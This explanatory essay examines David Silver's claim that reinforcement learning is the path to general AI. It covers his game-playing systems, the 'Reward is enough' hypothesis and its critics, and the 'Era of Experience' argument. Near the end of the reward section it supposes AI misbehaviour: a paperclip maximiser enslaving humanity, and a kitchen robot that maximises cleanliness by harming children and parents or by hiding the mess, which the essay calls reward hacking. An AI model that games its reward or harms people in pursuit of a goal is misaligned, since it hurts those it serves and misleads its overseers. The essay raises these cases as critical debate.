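# David Silver's claim that reinforcement learning is the path to general AI

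## What does Silver mean by "AI = RL", and how did his game-playing programs lead him there?

David Silver is a computer scientist who led the reinforcement learning research group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He was the lead researcher on AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go, and he now runs the London company Ineffable Intelligence. Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. For more than a decade Silver has argued that RL is the path to general AI, by which he means a single agent that can solve any task a human can. Language models, the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, instead start by learning to predict large amounts of human text, which researchers call pretraining. Silver holds that imitating human data alone cannot produce general intelligence.

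Silver came to this view through games. He programmed video games for five years after university, then took a year out to read about AI. When he read the standard RL textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, "something just connected", he told Communications of the ACM in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. He went to the University of Alberta to write a doctorate on computer Go under Sutton. In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, he recalled that his first learning program played against itself, learned which patterns of stones tended to lead to a win, and ended up beating him.

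### How reinforcement learning works

An RL problem has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, including its own body and people. At each step the agent takes an action and gets back an observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. In chess the observation is the board and the action is a move. The reward can stay at zero until the game ends, when it becomes +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The data an agent generates this way is called its experience.

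Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial he gave in 2016, listed three components that an agent may have. A policy is its rule for behaviour, a map from situations to actions. A value function is a prediction of future reward. A model is the agent's own representation of the environment, which it can use to look ahead before acting. The value of taking action a in situation s is the average of all the reward that follows, with later rewards counting for less:

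Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. At the start, the value of this sequence is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. One step later it is 0.9, and at the last step it is 1. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value that follows, which is called the Bellman equation. Many RL algorithms learn by adjusting their value estimates until the two sides of this equation match, so a win at move 200 can change the program's estimate for move 20.

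In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers attached, usually by people, and learns to reproduce those answers. An RL agent is not given the right answers. It finds out only how well its own choice turned out, and its choices determine what data it will see next. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver described supervised learning as taking everything humans know and distilling it into a program that does things the same way. He said an RL system works out for itself how to reach the goals that people set.

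### The slogans and the claims inside them

At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2015, Silver titled a slide "AI = RL". On it he called RL a general-purpose framework for artificial intelligence and "the essence of an intelligent agent". A year later, at another conference, ICML, he changed the equation to "AI = RL + DL", where DL is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In his account, RL defines the objective and deep learning gives the mechanism. This addition was consistent with the 2015 slide, which ended with the point that powerful RL needs powerful representations. In 2020 he told Lex Fridman that RL is "the study and the science and the problem of intelligence".

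The slogans combine three claims: that RL defines the problem of intelligence, that RL is the method that will solve it, and that human data is unnecessary. These claims need different evidence, and Silver has held some more firmly than others.

Silver's claim that RL defines the problem is a claim about framing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the RL formulation captures "most, if not all of the things that we mean by intelligence". He pointed out that the formulation does not require learning: an agent could maximise reward without it, though it would do poorly in any large and complex environment. A program that wins games cannot prove a definition of this kind. One has to ask whether the definition leaves anything out, and that question became the dispute over the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and three colleagues put forward in 2021.

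Silver was sometimes more careful about method. He urged Fridman to separate the problem from the solution, called RL "maybe not the only path, but a path towards AI", and wanted to keep an open mind about which algorithms would get there. Yet later in the same conversation he said he was not surprised that RL works, because he felt it was the only thing that ultimately could. The two remarks are compatible if the first refers to today's algorithms and the second to learning from experience in general. But that reading makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any future system that improved by acting would count as a success for RL.

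The claim about human data is logically separate from the other two. A researcher can accept that intelligence is reward maximisation, and that RL will produce it, and still begin with human examples to save time. AlphaGo began with human games, which Silver told Fridman were "an expedient step" and perhaps not the "holy grail" in the long term. His game-playing programs bear more directly on this claim than on the other two, because with each new program his team removed something that people had supplied.

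### From Atari to Lee Sedol

The first of the well-known systems was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which a DeepMind team including Silver published in *Nature* in February 2015. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The input was the raw pixels of the last four frames, the output was an estimated value for each of 18 joystick and button positions, and the reward was the change in score. Earlier attempts to combine RL with neural networks had mostly failed because learning was unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network trained on long runs of similar data, and its target values shifted whenever the network changed. The DQN team stored past experience, replayed it in random order, and held the target values fixed for a while between updates. In Breakout, an agent without these two techniques scored 3, and an agent with both scored 317.

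DQN beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of 49 games, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score. People supplied the game emulator, the score and the list of buttons, but no examples of play. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new agent for each. The results were very uneven. In a chart accompanying a blog post by Silver (2016), also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQN reaches 2,539% of the human level in Video Pinball and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands long sequences of correct moves. Later agents that used other methods of exploration made progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

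Go was much harder. It has around 10^170 possible positions, and nobody knew how to write down what makes a position good. Silver told Fridman that when a million-dollar prize for beating a professional expired in 2000, the strongest program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

AlphaGo combined several kinds of learning, as Silver, Huang and colleagues explained in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games people played on an online server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by self-play, in which a program produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of games against the original. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a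 given position. During a match, a tree search used these networks to explore promising lines of play, and played out quick simulated games with a simpler policy built on handcrafted patterns.

At its strongest, AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to propose moves and one trained on self-play to judge positions. In the paper's experiments, a value network trained on complete human games memorised results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When the team instead used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play could supply as much fresh data as the network needed. But the policy network trained only on human moves worked better inside the search than the stronger version that RL had refined. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because human players consider a varied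 set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and commentators suspected that the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver has cited it ever since as an example of a machine discovering something outside human knowledge. It is good evidence that RL can take a program beyond the examples it started from, but it doesn't show that the program could have done without them.

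AlphaGo's one defeat also mattered to Silver's thinking. His team knew that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a gap in its understanding of a position that lasted for tens of moves, so before the match he predicted a 4–1 win. Lee won the fourth game by finding such a gap.

### Taking the human games away

Silver told Fridman that he gave self-play alone about even odds of matching AlphaGo. In 2017 came the result, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero began from random play and used no human games. Its single neural network takes a board position and produces move probabilities p and a value v, its forecast of the result. For each move the program runs 1,600 simulations in a tree search that the network guides. The search arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the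 network had offered. When the game ends with result z, the program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better targets for the next round. Each training step resembles supervised learning, since the network learns to match given answers, but these answers come from the program's own search and game results, and they improve as the program does.

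After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that version 100–0. This score is the most famous result in the case against human data, but it reflects several changes, including a newer network design. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added roughly 600 Elo points. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning.

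Two other comparisons in the paper better isolate the effect of human data. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to imitate human moves. It predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The second was with AlphaGo Master, which shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master had itself won all 60 of its online games against the best human professionals, so starting from human data had not held it to a human level. The experiments show that human games are unnecessary in Go and suggest that a program may become somewhat stronger without them. They do not show that a system that starts with imitation and continues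 with RL must stop at the human ceiling.

The same paper lists what people still supplied to AlphaGo Zero: perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the 19 × 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

Silver says self-play worked because RL corrects its own errors. If a program expects to win and then loses, the result exposes the mistake, and more training repairs it. His team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and he told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero, the next program, evaluated all of them correctly. Building on this idea, he made a testable prediction to Fridman that someone could rerun AlphaZero with more computing power and beat the old version 100–0, that someone else could do the same a couple of years later, and that this would continue for at least his lifetime.

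### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero dropped the board symmetries too, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) do not have them. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied one algorithm to chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings. Existing chess and shogi engines relied on handcrafted rules for evaluating positions and many special search tricks, which people had developed over decades. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game. It surpassed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi engine Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating the games.

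In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, lost only eight shogi games to Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine. In *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues called these results preliminary. Fuller tests showed a smaller margin in chess. Scientific American reported 155 wins and six losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish, with the rest drawn. AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo.

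According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, AlphaZero was the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that mastered chess could not play Go. In 2019, Silver told MIT Technology Review that his team got its results in specialised domains by devoting a massive amount of computing power to one task, while a person can adapt when the rules change and does not need "another 2,000 years" to work out how to play. He said that matching the full range of the human mind was "still a long way off".

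AlphaZero needed the rules of a game for its search, to know what position would follow each move it considered. MuZero instead learns its own model of how the game responds and plans with that. Silver told Communications of the ACM that MuZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi just as quickly as AlphaZero. It also beat earlier results on Atari games, where his group had previously had to work without lookahead planning. This was a step towards his larger claim, because a program that needs to be given the rules in order to plan is of little use in situations that have none.

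AlphaStar, which Silver co-led, fits the story least well. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which opponents build and command armies in real time and see only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, and only then by RL against versions of itself. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019. By then DeepMind had already shown in three board games that it could do without human examples, but it went back to them for StarCraft, a messier game. Silver called the use of human data in AlphaGo expedient, and the same could be said of AlphaStar. But then the claim that human data is dispensable for StarCraft rests on principle, because AlphaStar did not demonstrate it.

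### What games supply

Silver and colleagues wrote that the AlphaGo Zero method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see everything. The reason is mathematical. Silver told Fridman that correcting one error can create another, but that in two-player games of this kind, repeated self-improvement is certain to lead to optimal play if the program has enough memory to represent every position. This guarantee made him confident that progress would continue, but it does not automatically extend to settings such as a company, a hospital or a conversation.

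Games can also be simulated exactly and with little computation. AlphaGo Zero used its simulator to generate millions of complete games in three days, and to work out exactly what each possible move would lead to during search. That exactness matters for planning. Silver warned in a 2016 tutorial that when an agent plans with a model it has learned, small errors compound, until the predicted rewards at the end of a long sequence are "totally wrong". He then turned to Go as an example of what happens when the model is perfect. MuZero removed the need for a perfect model in planning, but it still learned from enormous numbers of games in a simulator that always applied the rules correctly and where mistakes did no harm. Silver acknowledged in 2020 that the real world is different, telling Fridman that it is messy and "no one gives us the rules".

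Lastly, a game has a score that nobody disputes, though even in Go this took some care. The usual human scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders, so the AlphaGo Zero team trained with a different scoring rule that a computer can always apply. The change did not alter what it means to win at Go. Silver has insisted that an intelligent system needs an ultimate goal against which people can measure it, but for most of what people want from a general AI, somebody would first have to decide what to measure.

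## Is maximising reward enough for general intelligence?

Outside games, somebody has to decide what an agent's reward should measure. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed that this choice may hardly matter for producing intelligence. They argued that an agent pursuing almost any simple goal in a complicated enough world would need perception, memory, language and the other abilities that people call intelligence. Silver's co-authors were Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor.

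### The hypothesis and its examples

Silver and colleagues first put the agent and environment into symbols. The agent's action Aₜ at time t can depend on its whole history of observations and actions, Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ. The agent is therefore a function α from histories to actions, and the environment is a function ε that returns the next observation:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ)

Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ)

The term ηₜ stands for chance. Each observation includes the reward Rₜ, a single number, or scalar. The agent's task is to maximise some total of these rewards, such as their sum, discounted sum or average per step. It has limited memory and must act in real time. For example, a lion keeps attacking while its prey decides whether to run.

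The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they help an agent maximise reward. Silver and colleagues claim that an agent with some practical goal would develop language without being rewarded for language itself, because talking would help it achieve that goal. This goes beyond the truism that a designer can get any particular behaviour by rewarding it, such as getting grammar by rewarding a program for each grammatical sentence.

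The first example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel rewarded for minimising hunger. It must tell good nuts from bad, handle them in wind and snow, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional human inspection. The robot must recognise dirty utensils in clutter and glare, and remember where they belong. It needs language to predict messes from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

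Researchers have usually treated such abilities as separate problems, each with its own objective, and then struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains both why an agent has each ability and how the abilities fit together. They cite AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames with winning as its only goal.

One example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It could gather a few just by recognising pebbles and picking them up, but to gather as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, invent machinery and found a corporation. A squirrel would need much the same skills whether its reward were survival time or number of offspring. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities, because the difficulty of the world is what makes intelligence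 necessary.

This argument depends heavily on the environment. McGill University's course slides on the paper, *Reward is Enough*, propose "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, and describe most environments in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough". The argument also depends on the word "maximise", because an agent that only had to collect ten pebbles would not need a corporation to do it.

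Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their 2021 hypothesis with Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. Their hypothesis is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues any one reward, so either could be true without the other.

### From what an agent needs to what it learns

The argument has two steps of very different strength. The first is that in a rich enough world, any behaviour that maximises reward must exhibit the abilities that world requires. This is almost a matter of logic, because if collecting a billion pebbles requires planning, then any agent that collects them must be able to plan.

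A theorem from Google DeepMind gives this step some mathematical support for one ability, knowing how the world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can carry out any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They offered the agent choices between pairs of incompatible goals. Its choices reveal which goal is more likely to succeed, and from enough of them one can estimate P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

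|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with P = 0.5 and a flawless agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 201. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have an accurate model of its world, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues also proved that this conclusion does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, and shows that the theorem needs only goals built from two different subgoals.

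The theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals on request, whereas the squirrel and the pebble collector have one reward each. It applies to them only if a single reward in a rich world forces an agent to master many subgoals. Silver and colleagues believe this, but they argue for it by example. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent, so it doesn't explain how an agent could become competent.

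The second step, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture, is that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a complex environment would in practice acquire these abilities. They suggest that this would offer "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience the agent would need (its sample efficiency). They accept that the result will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

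"Reward is enough" also acknowledges that some knowledge has to come before experience. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Evolution gave the gazelle that knowledge, and a designer would have to give it to a machine. The squirrel is better evidence for the first step than for the second, because a squirrel is born with some knowledge.

One objection is that a single number gives an agent too little information to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that the agent can also learn from everything else it observes. It can predict future observations, build a model for planning, or watch other agents, so long as all this serves the reward. This reply makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also means that reward may provide only a small part of the information the agent learns from.

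### Language, imitation and rival objectives

By 2021 language models had made rapid progress by predicting text. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that prediction would produce the full range of human language. People use words to get things done, as a salesperson does when adapting a pitch to the customer. Useful language also depends on the situation. A miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks, and a farmer about the fertility of soil. Existing text may not cover new problems, such as finding the most effective language to control a new disease. On Silver and colleagues' account, an agent learns to understand "danger" because doing so helps it avoid harm, and to give a command such as "fetch" because the command gets a useful result.

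Silver and colleagues similarly regard imitation as one of the things a reward maximiser may learn to do, with other people as part of its environment, so the hypothesis does not rule out learning from people. The usual method of imitation in AI, behavioural cloning, trains a program to reproduce a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has a harder task because it has no such record, its body differs from hers, and some of what it sees people do is not worth copying.

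Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers sometimes measure it by testing an agent in many separate environments. Silver and colleagues think that maximising one reward in one environment could be enough to produce general intelligence, if the environment is as varied as the natural world. For example, an artificial agent that only tried to preserve its battery life might still need to master many subgoals.

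"Reward is Enough" also considers alternatives to maximising reward. Prediction and other forms of unsupervised learning, which find patterns in data without being given answers, can help an agent understand its experience but do not tell it what to do. Learning from a fixed set of data works only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The paper treats evolution as a special case of maximising reward, with reproductive success as the reward.

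Silver and colleagues are right that prediction "in isolation" cannot produce an agent that pursues goals, because a prediction objective never selects an action. But prediction could still create most of the agent's abilities, with reward needed only to direct them. Their argument does not determine how much each would contribute.

### Is the hypothesis testable?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also found it circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compared this to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

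Sutton gave the best reply in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He agreed that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition", but said reward is enough for the problem and not for the solution. He compared RL to the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level of explanation, which covers what a system computes and why, while other levels cover how. On this reading, Roitblat is right that part of the hypothesis is a definition, and people should judge a definition by its usefulness.

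The pebble example goes beyond a definition because it can be tested. Researchers could place agents in the same rich world, give each a different simple reward, and measure their language or planning without referring to reward. The hypothesis would gain support if these abilities appeared, but if they did not, a defender could always answer that the world was too simple or the learner too weak. Silver and colleagues never specified how rich a world or how good a learner they had in mind, so Roitblat's charge of vagueness holds on this point.

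Roitblat's other objection is that reward can only select among actions that are already available. AlphaZero could choose only among legal moves, and could not have stacked the stones or thrown the board on the floor. A reader replied in a comment below the article that Silver's group never assumed a blank brain, and that selection by survival and reproduction built the inherited learning mechanisms. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that he had seen many arguments of this form and that neural networks had always eventually performed the tasks in question. A more direct answer is that although designers supply the elementary actions, an agent can combine them into sequences that nobody supplied. An agent that can press keys can in principle write any program, but finding a useful one among so many is hard, which brings back the problem of sample efficiency.

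In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022) of JPMorgan's AI research group called the hypothesis a reincarnation of radical behaviourism, the school of psychology led by B. F. Skinner that explained behaviour through an organism's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison, and answered that an RL agent can build and use internal states. Glukhov replied that Skinner also allowed for internal states but considered them secondary. Sutton told AIhub that RL researchers spend their time on the algorithms inside the agent, which behaviourists left out.

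Both have a point, since RL as a field studies the inside of the agent, while the 2021 hypothesis deliberately makes no assumption about it. It matters more whether the old objections to behaviourism still apply. Roitblat recalls the linguist Noam Chomsky's objection that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner had to suppose that some past reward explained the remark, but could not identify it. Explaining human behaviour by reward runs into the same problem. Glukhov notes that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and that crime often pays worse than the alternatives. One can add fulfilment or status to the reward, but a reward that can be adjusted afterwards will fit whatever people do. This problem does not arise with a machine, because its designers specified the reward before training began.

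### Can one number hold several goals?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that reward maximisation could produce some abilities, including knowledge, imitation and basic language. They objected to representing reward as a single number, because animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and most tasks outside board games involve conflicting objectives. They wanted agents to receive a vector, with a separate reward for each objective.

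Suppose a self-driving taxi can behave in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. The first is reckless, the second barely moves, and the third is a compromise. A weighted sum of the scores, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, gives totals of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum never picks the compromise.

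A different formula picks the compromise. If the taxi's score is the smaller of its two numbers, the three options score 0, 0 and 4. That score is still a single number, so the example shows that weighted sums can fail, but not that scalar reward does. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when goals have strict priorities, so that any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in speed. If safety and speed both vary continuously, no single number can represent that ranking.

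Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a vector reward makes an agent more adaptable. If it has learned separately about speed and safety, it can change its behaviour almost at once when its owner's priorities change. This is a good reason to build agents that way, but it doesn't show that an agent with a scalar reward could never become intelligent. Vamplew and colleagues grant that evolution, with the single objective of reproduction, produced animals with many internal drives, but they think it more practical to design the separate objectives directly.

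Steven Byrnes, in an essay also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, gives an example of why separate signals help. Someone designing a songbird's brain could reward the bird more the better it sings. That reward would be meant to teach the bird its song, but it would also affect how the bird decides when to sing and when to look for food.

Sutton thinks a single numerical reward could explain the variety of human motives. He told AIhub that people who want both a fancy car and a nice home still choose between them, which suggests to him that these are strategies for obtaining one underlying reward. He intends to keep this idea as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but making choices does not show that people are maximising anything. They could choose inconsistently, or stop at the first option that is good enough.

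The critics also worry about safety. Vamplew and colleagues note that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity to do so. Glukhov observes that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the children and their parents. Less drastically, it could hide the mess, which *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions as an example of reward hacking. These objections assume that a simple reward can produce a very capable agent. They challenge the idea that the choice of reward hardly matters. The choice may have little effect on how intelligent an agent becomes, but it plainly matters for what the agent then does. Silver and colleagues did not discuss safety in the paper, but they noted that people can supply the reward through feedback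 when a goal is too fuzzy to write down.

### Which goals can a reward represent?

The dispute over single numbers has an exact answer for Sutton's reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history happens. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

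- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

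The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and guarantee that a person's preferences amount to maximising the average of some utility u. The fifth allows that utility to be split into a reward for each step:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history h with experience t placed in front of it. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that the discount can change from one experience to the next.

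The taxi shows how a sensible goal can break independence. Suppose its owner averages the speed scores and the safety scores separately over many trips, and wants the lower average to be as high as possible. The compromise (4, 4) then beats the reckless option (10, 0) by 4 to 0. Mixing each of them half and half with the option that barely moves, (0, 10), gives averages of (2, 7) for the compromise and (5, 5) for the reckless option, so the reckless mixture wins by 5 to 2. The preference has reversed, so no reward of this kind can represent the goal. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints, such as maximising income while keeping average risk below a limit, can fail in the same way.

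Some failures are easier to repair. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment, there is some division of behaviours into good and bad that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. For example, an agent with two states and two actions might be required to take a different action in each state, with either assignment acceptable. Such a reward cannot express this requirement because it depends on only one choice at a time, but it can if the agent's state includes a record of its earlier choice. Precup and Singh, who co-wrote the theorem, also co-wrote "Reward is enough" with two others that year, so they knew that rewards have limits.

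Recent work has mostly qualified the reward hypothesis without rejecting RL. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think RL is a good candidate for a general science of agents, but want researchers to recognise what they give up when they express a goal as a reward. For example, the completeness axiom assumes that any two outcomes can be compared, which excludes values that people may find impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds that even where a reward can express a goal, it is not always the simplest way.

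Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, come closest to challenging the squirrel example. They agree that a scalar reward can represent many drives, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include how hungry the animal is. But they object that a biological drive often serves to keep the animal within a limit, since the wrong body temperature or acidity can kill it. An animal that gathers food while keeping its average risk below a set level has a constrained goal, and its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, doing so half the time. With a standard scalar reward, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. If Hamidi and Deacon are right, "maximising satiation" is a poor description of what a squirrel does, which weakens the 2021 paper as an account of natural intelligence.

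The theorem does much less to undermine the proposal for building artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues say they address Sutton's hypothesis, not the 2021 one. The pebble collector's goal meets all five conditions, so a reward can represent it perfectly, but the theorem does not show whether an agent with that reward would ever learn to do more than pick up pebbles.

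## Why does he think that learning from human data will not get there?

Most recent AI systems have learned mainly from what people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that this source was nearing its limit and that future agents would learn mostly from experience. The paper, a chapter for a book from MIT Press, reports no new experiments and relies on reasoning and the systems it cites.

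Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they say that imitation "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. Their paper does not make the stronger claim that developers should drop human data altogether, which would need different evidence.

### The limits of human data

One of Silver and Sutton's arguments is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They add that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurements. They also argue that artificial data produced by a fixed procedure would not solve the problem, because an improving agent soon outgrows any such procedure. Experience, by contrast, gets more demanding as the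 agent gets better. In self-play, for example, the opponent improves whenever the program does.

They also point out that theorems and technologies nobody has found yet are not in the human record. But a system trained on that record could still make discoveries that combine known ideas in new ways. Human mathematicians, too, learn from textbooks before they prove anything new.

Silver and Sutton think that learning by imitating people leaves out testing ideas against reality. They imagine that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments, and they say an agent that can't run experiments becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

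Silver and Sutton's remaining argument is about human raters. After pretraining, developers commonly refine a language model with RL from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Silver's objection to this form of RL is that the rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A doctor, for example, may approve a piece of health advice without ever finding out whether the patient got better. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and say it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent because it cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. A rater might well have marked down AlphaGo's surprising move 37. But this ceiling can be higher than the rater's own ability, since people often recognise a good proof that they could not have found.

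Silver made a similar case that month in *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry. He contrasted AlphaZero, which surpassed human players without learning from human examples, with language models, which depend on human data and feedback. He said that AI researchers need to explore learning from experience to reach artificial superintelligence.

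In September he gave a different kind of reason at a conference in Heidelberg. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports him saying that supplying human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. He showed a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. His argument gives scientists a good reason to study learning without human data, but it gives people who only want a capable system less reason to avoid such data.

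### Four changes

Silver and Sutton want agents to have long streams of experience. A language model typically deals with a short conversation and carries little or nothing over to the next. An agent with its own stream could follow a person's sleep, diet and activity for months and keep adjusting its advice. It could also take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do some short-term harm, because they help later.

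Its actions and observations would also be richer than text. Some agents already operate a computer through the same screen and controls that people use. Silver and Sutton expect agents to run code, monitor environmental sensors, point telescopes and control robotic arms in laboratories.

The agent's rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from what happens in the environment. An agent that teaches a language could use exam results, and one that looks for stronger materials could use measurements of tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence of the agent's recipe, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be tasty is prejudging it.

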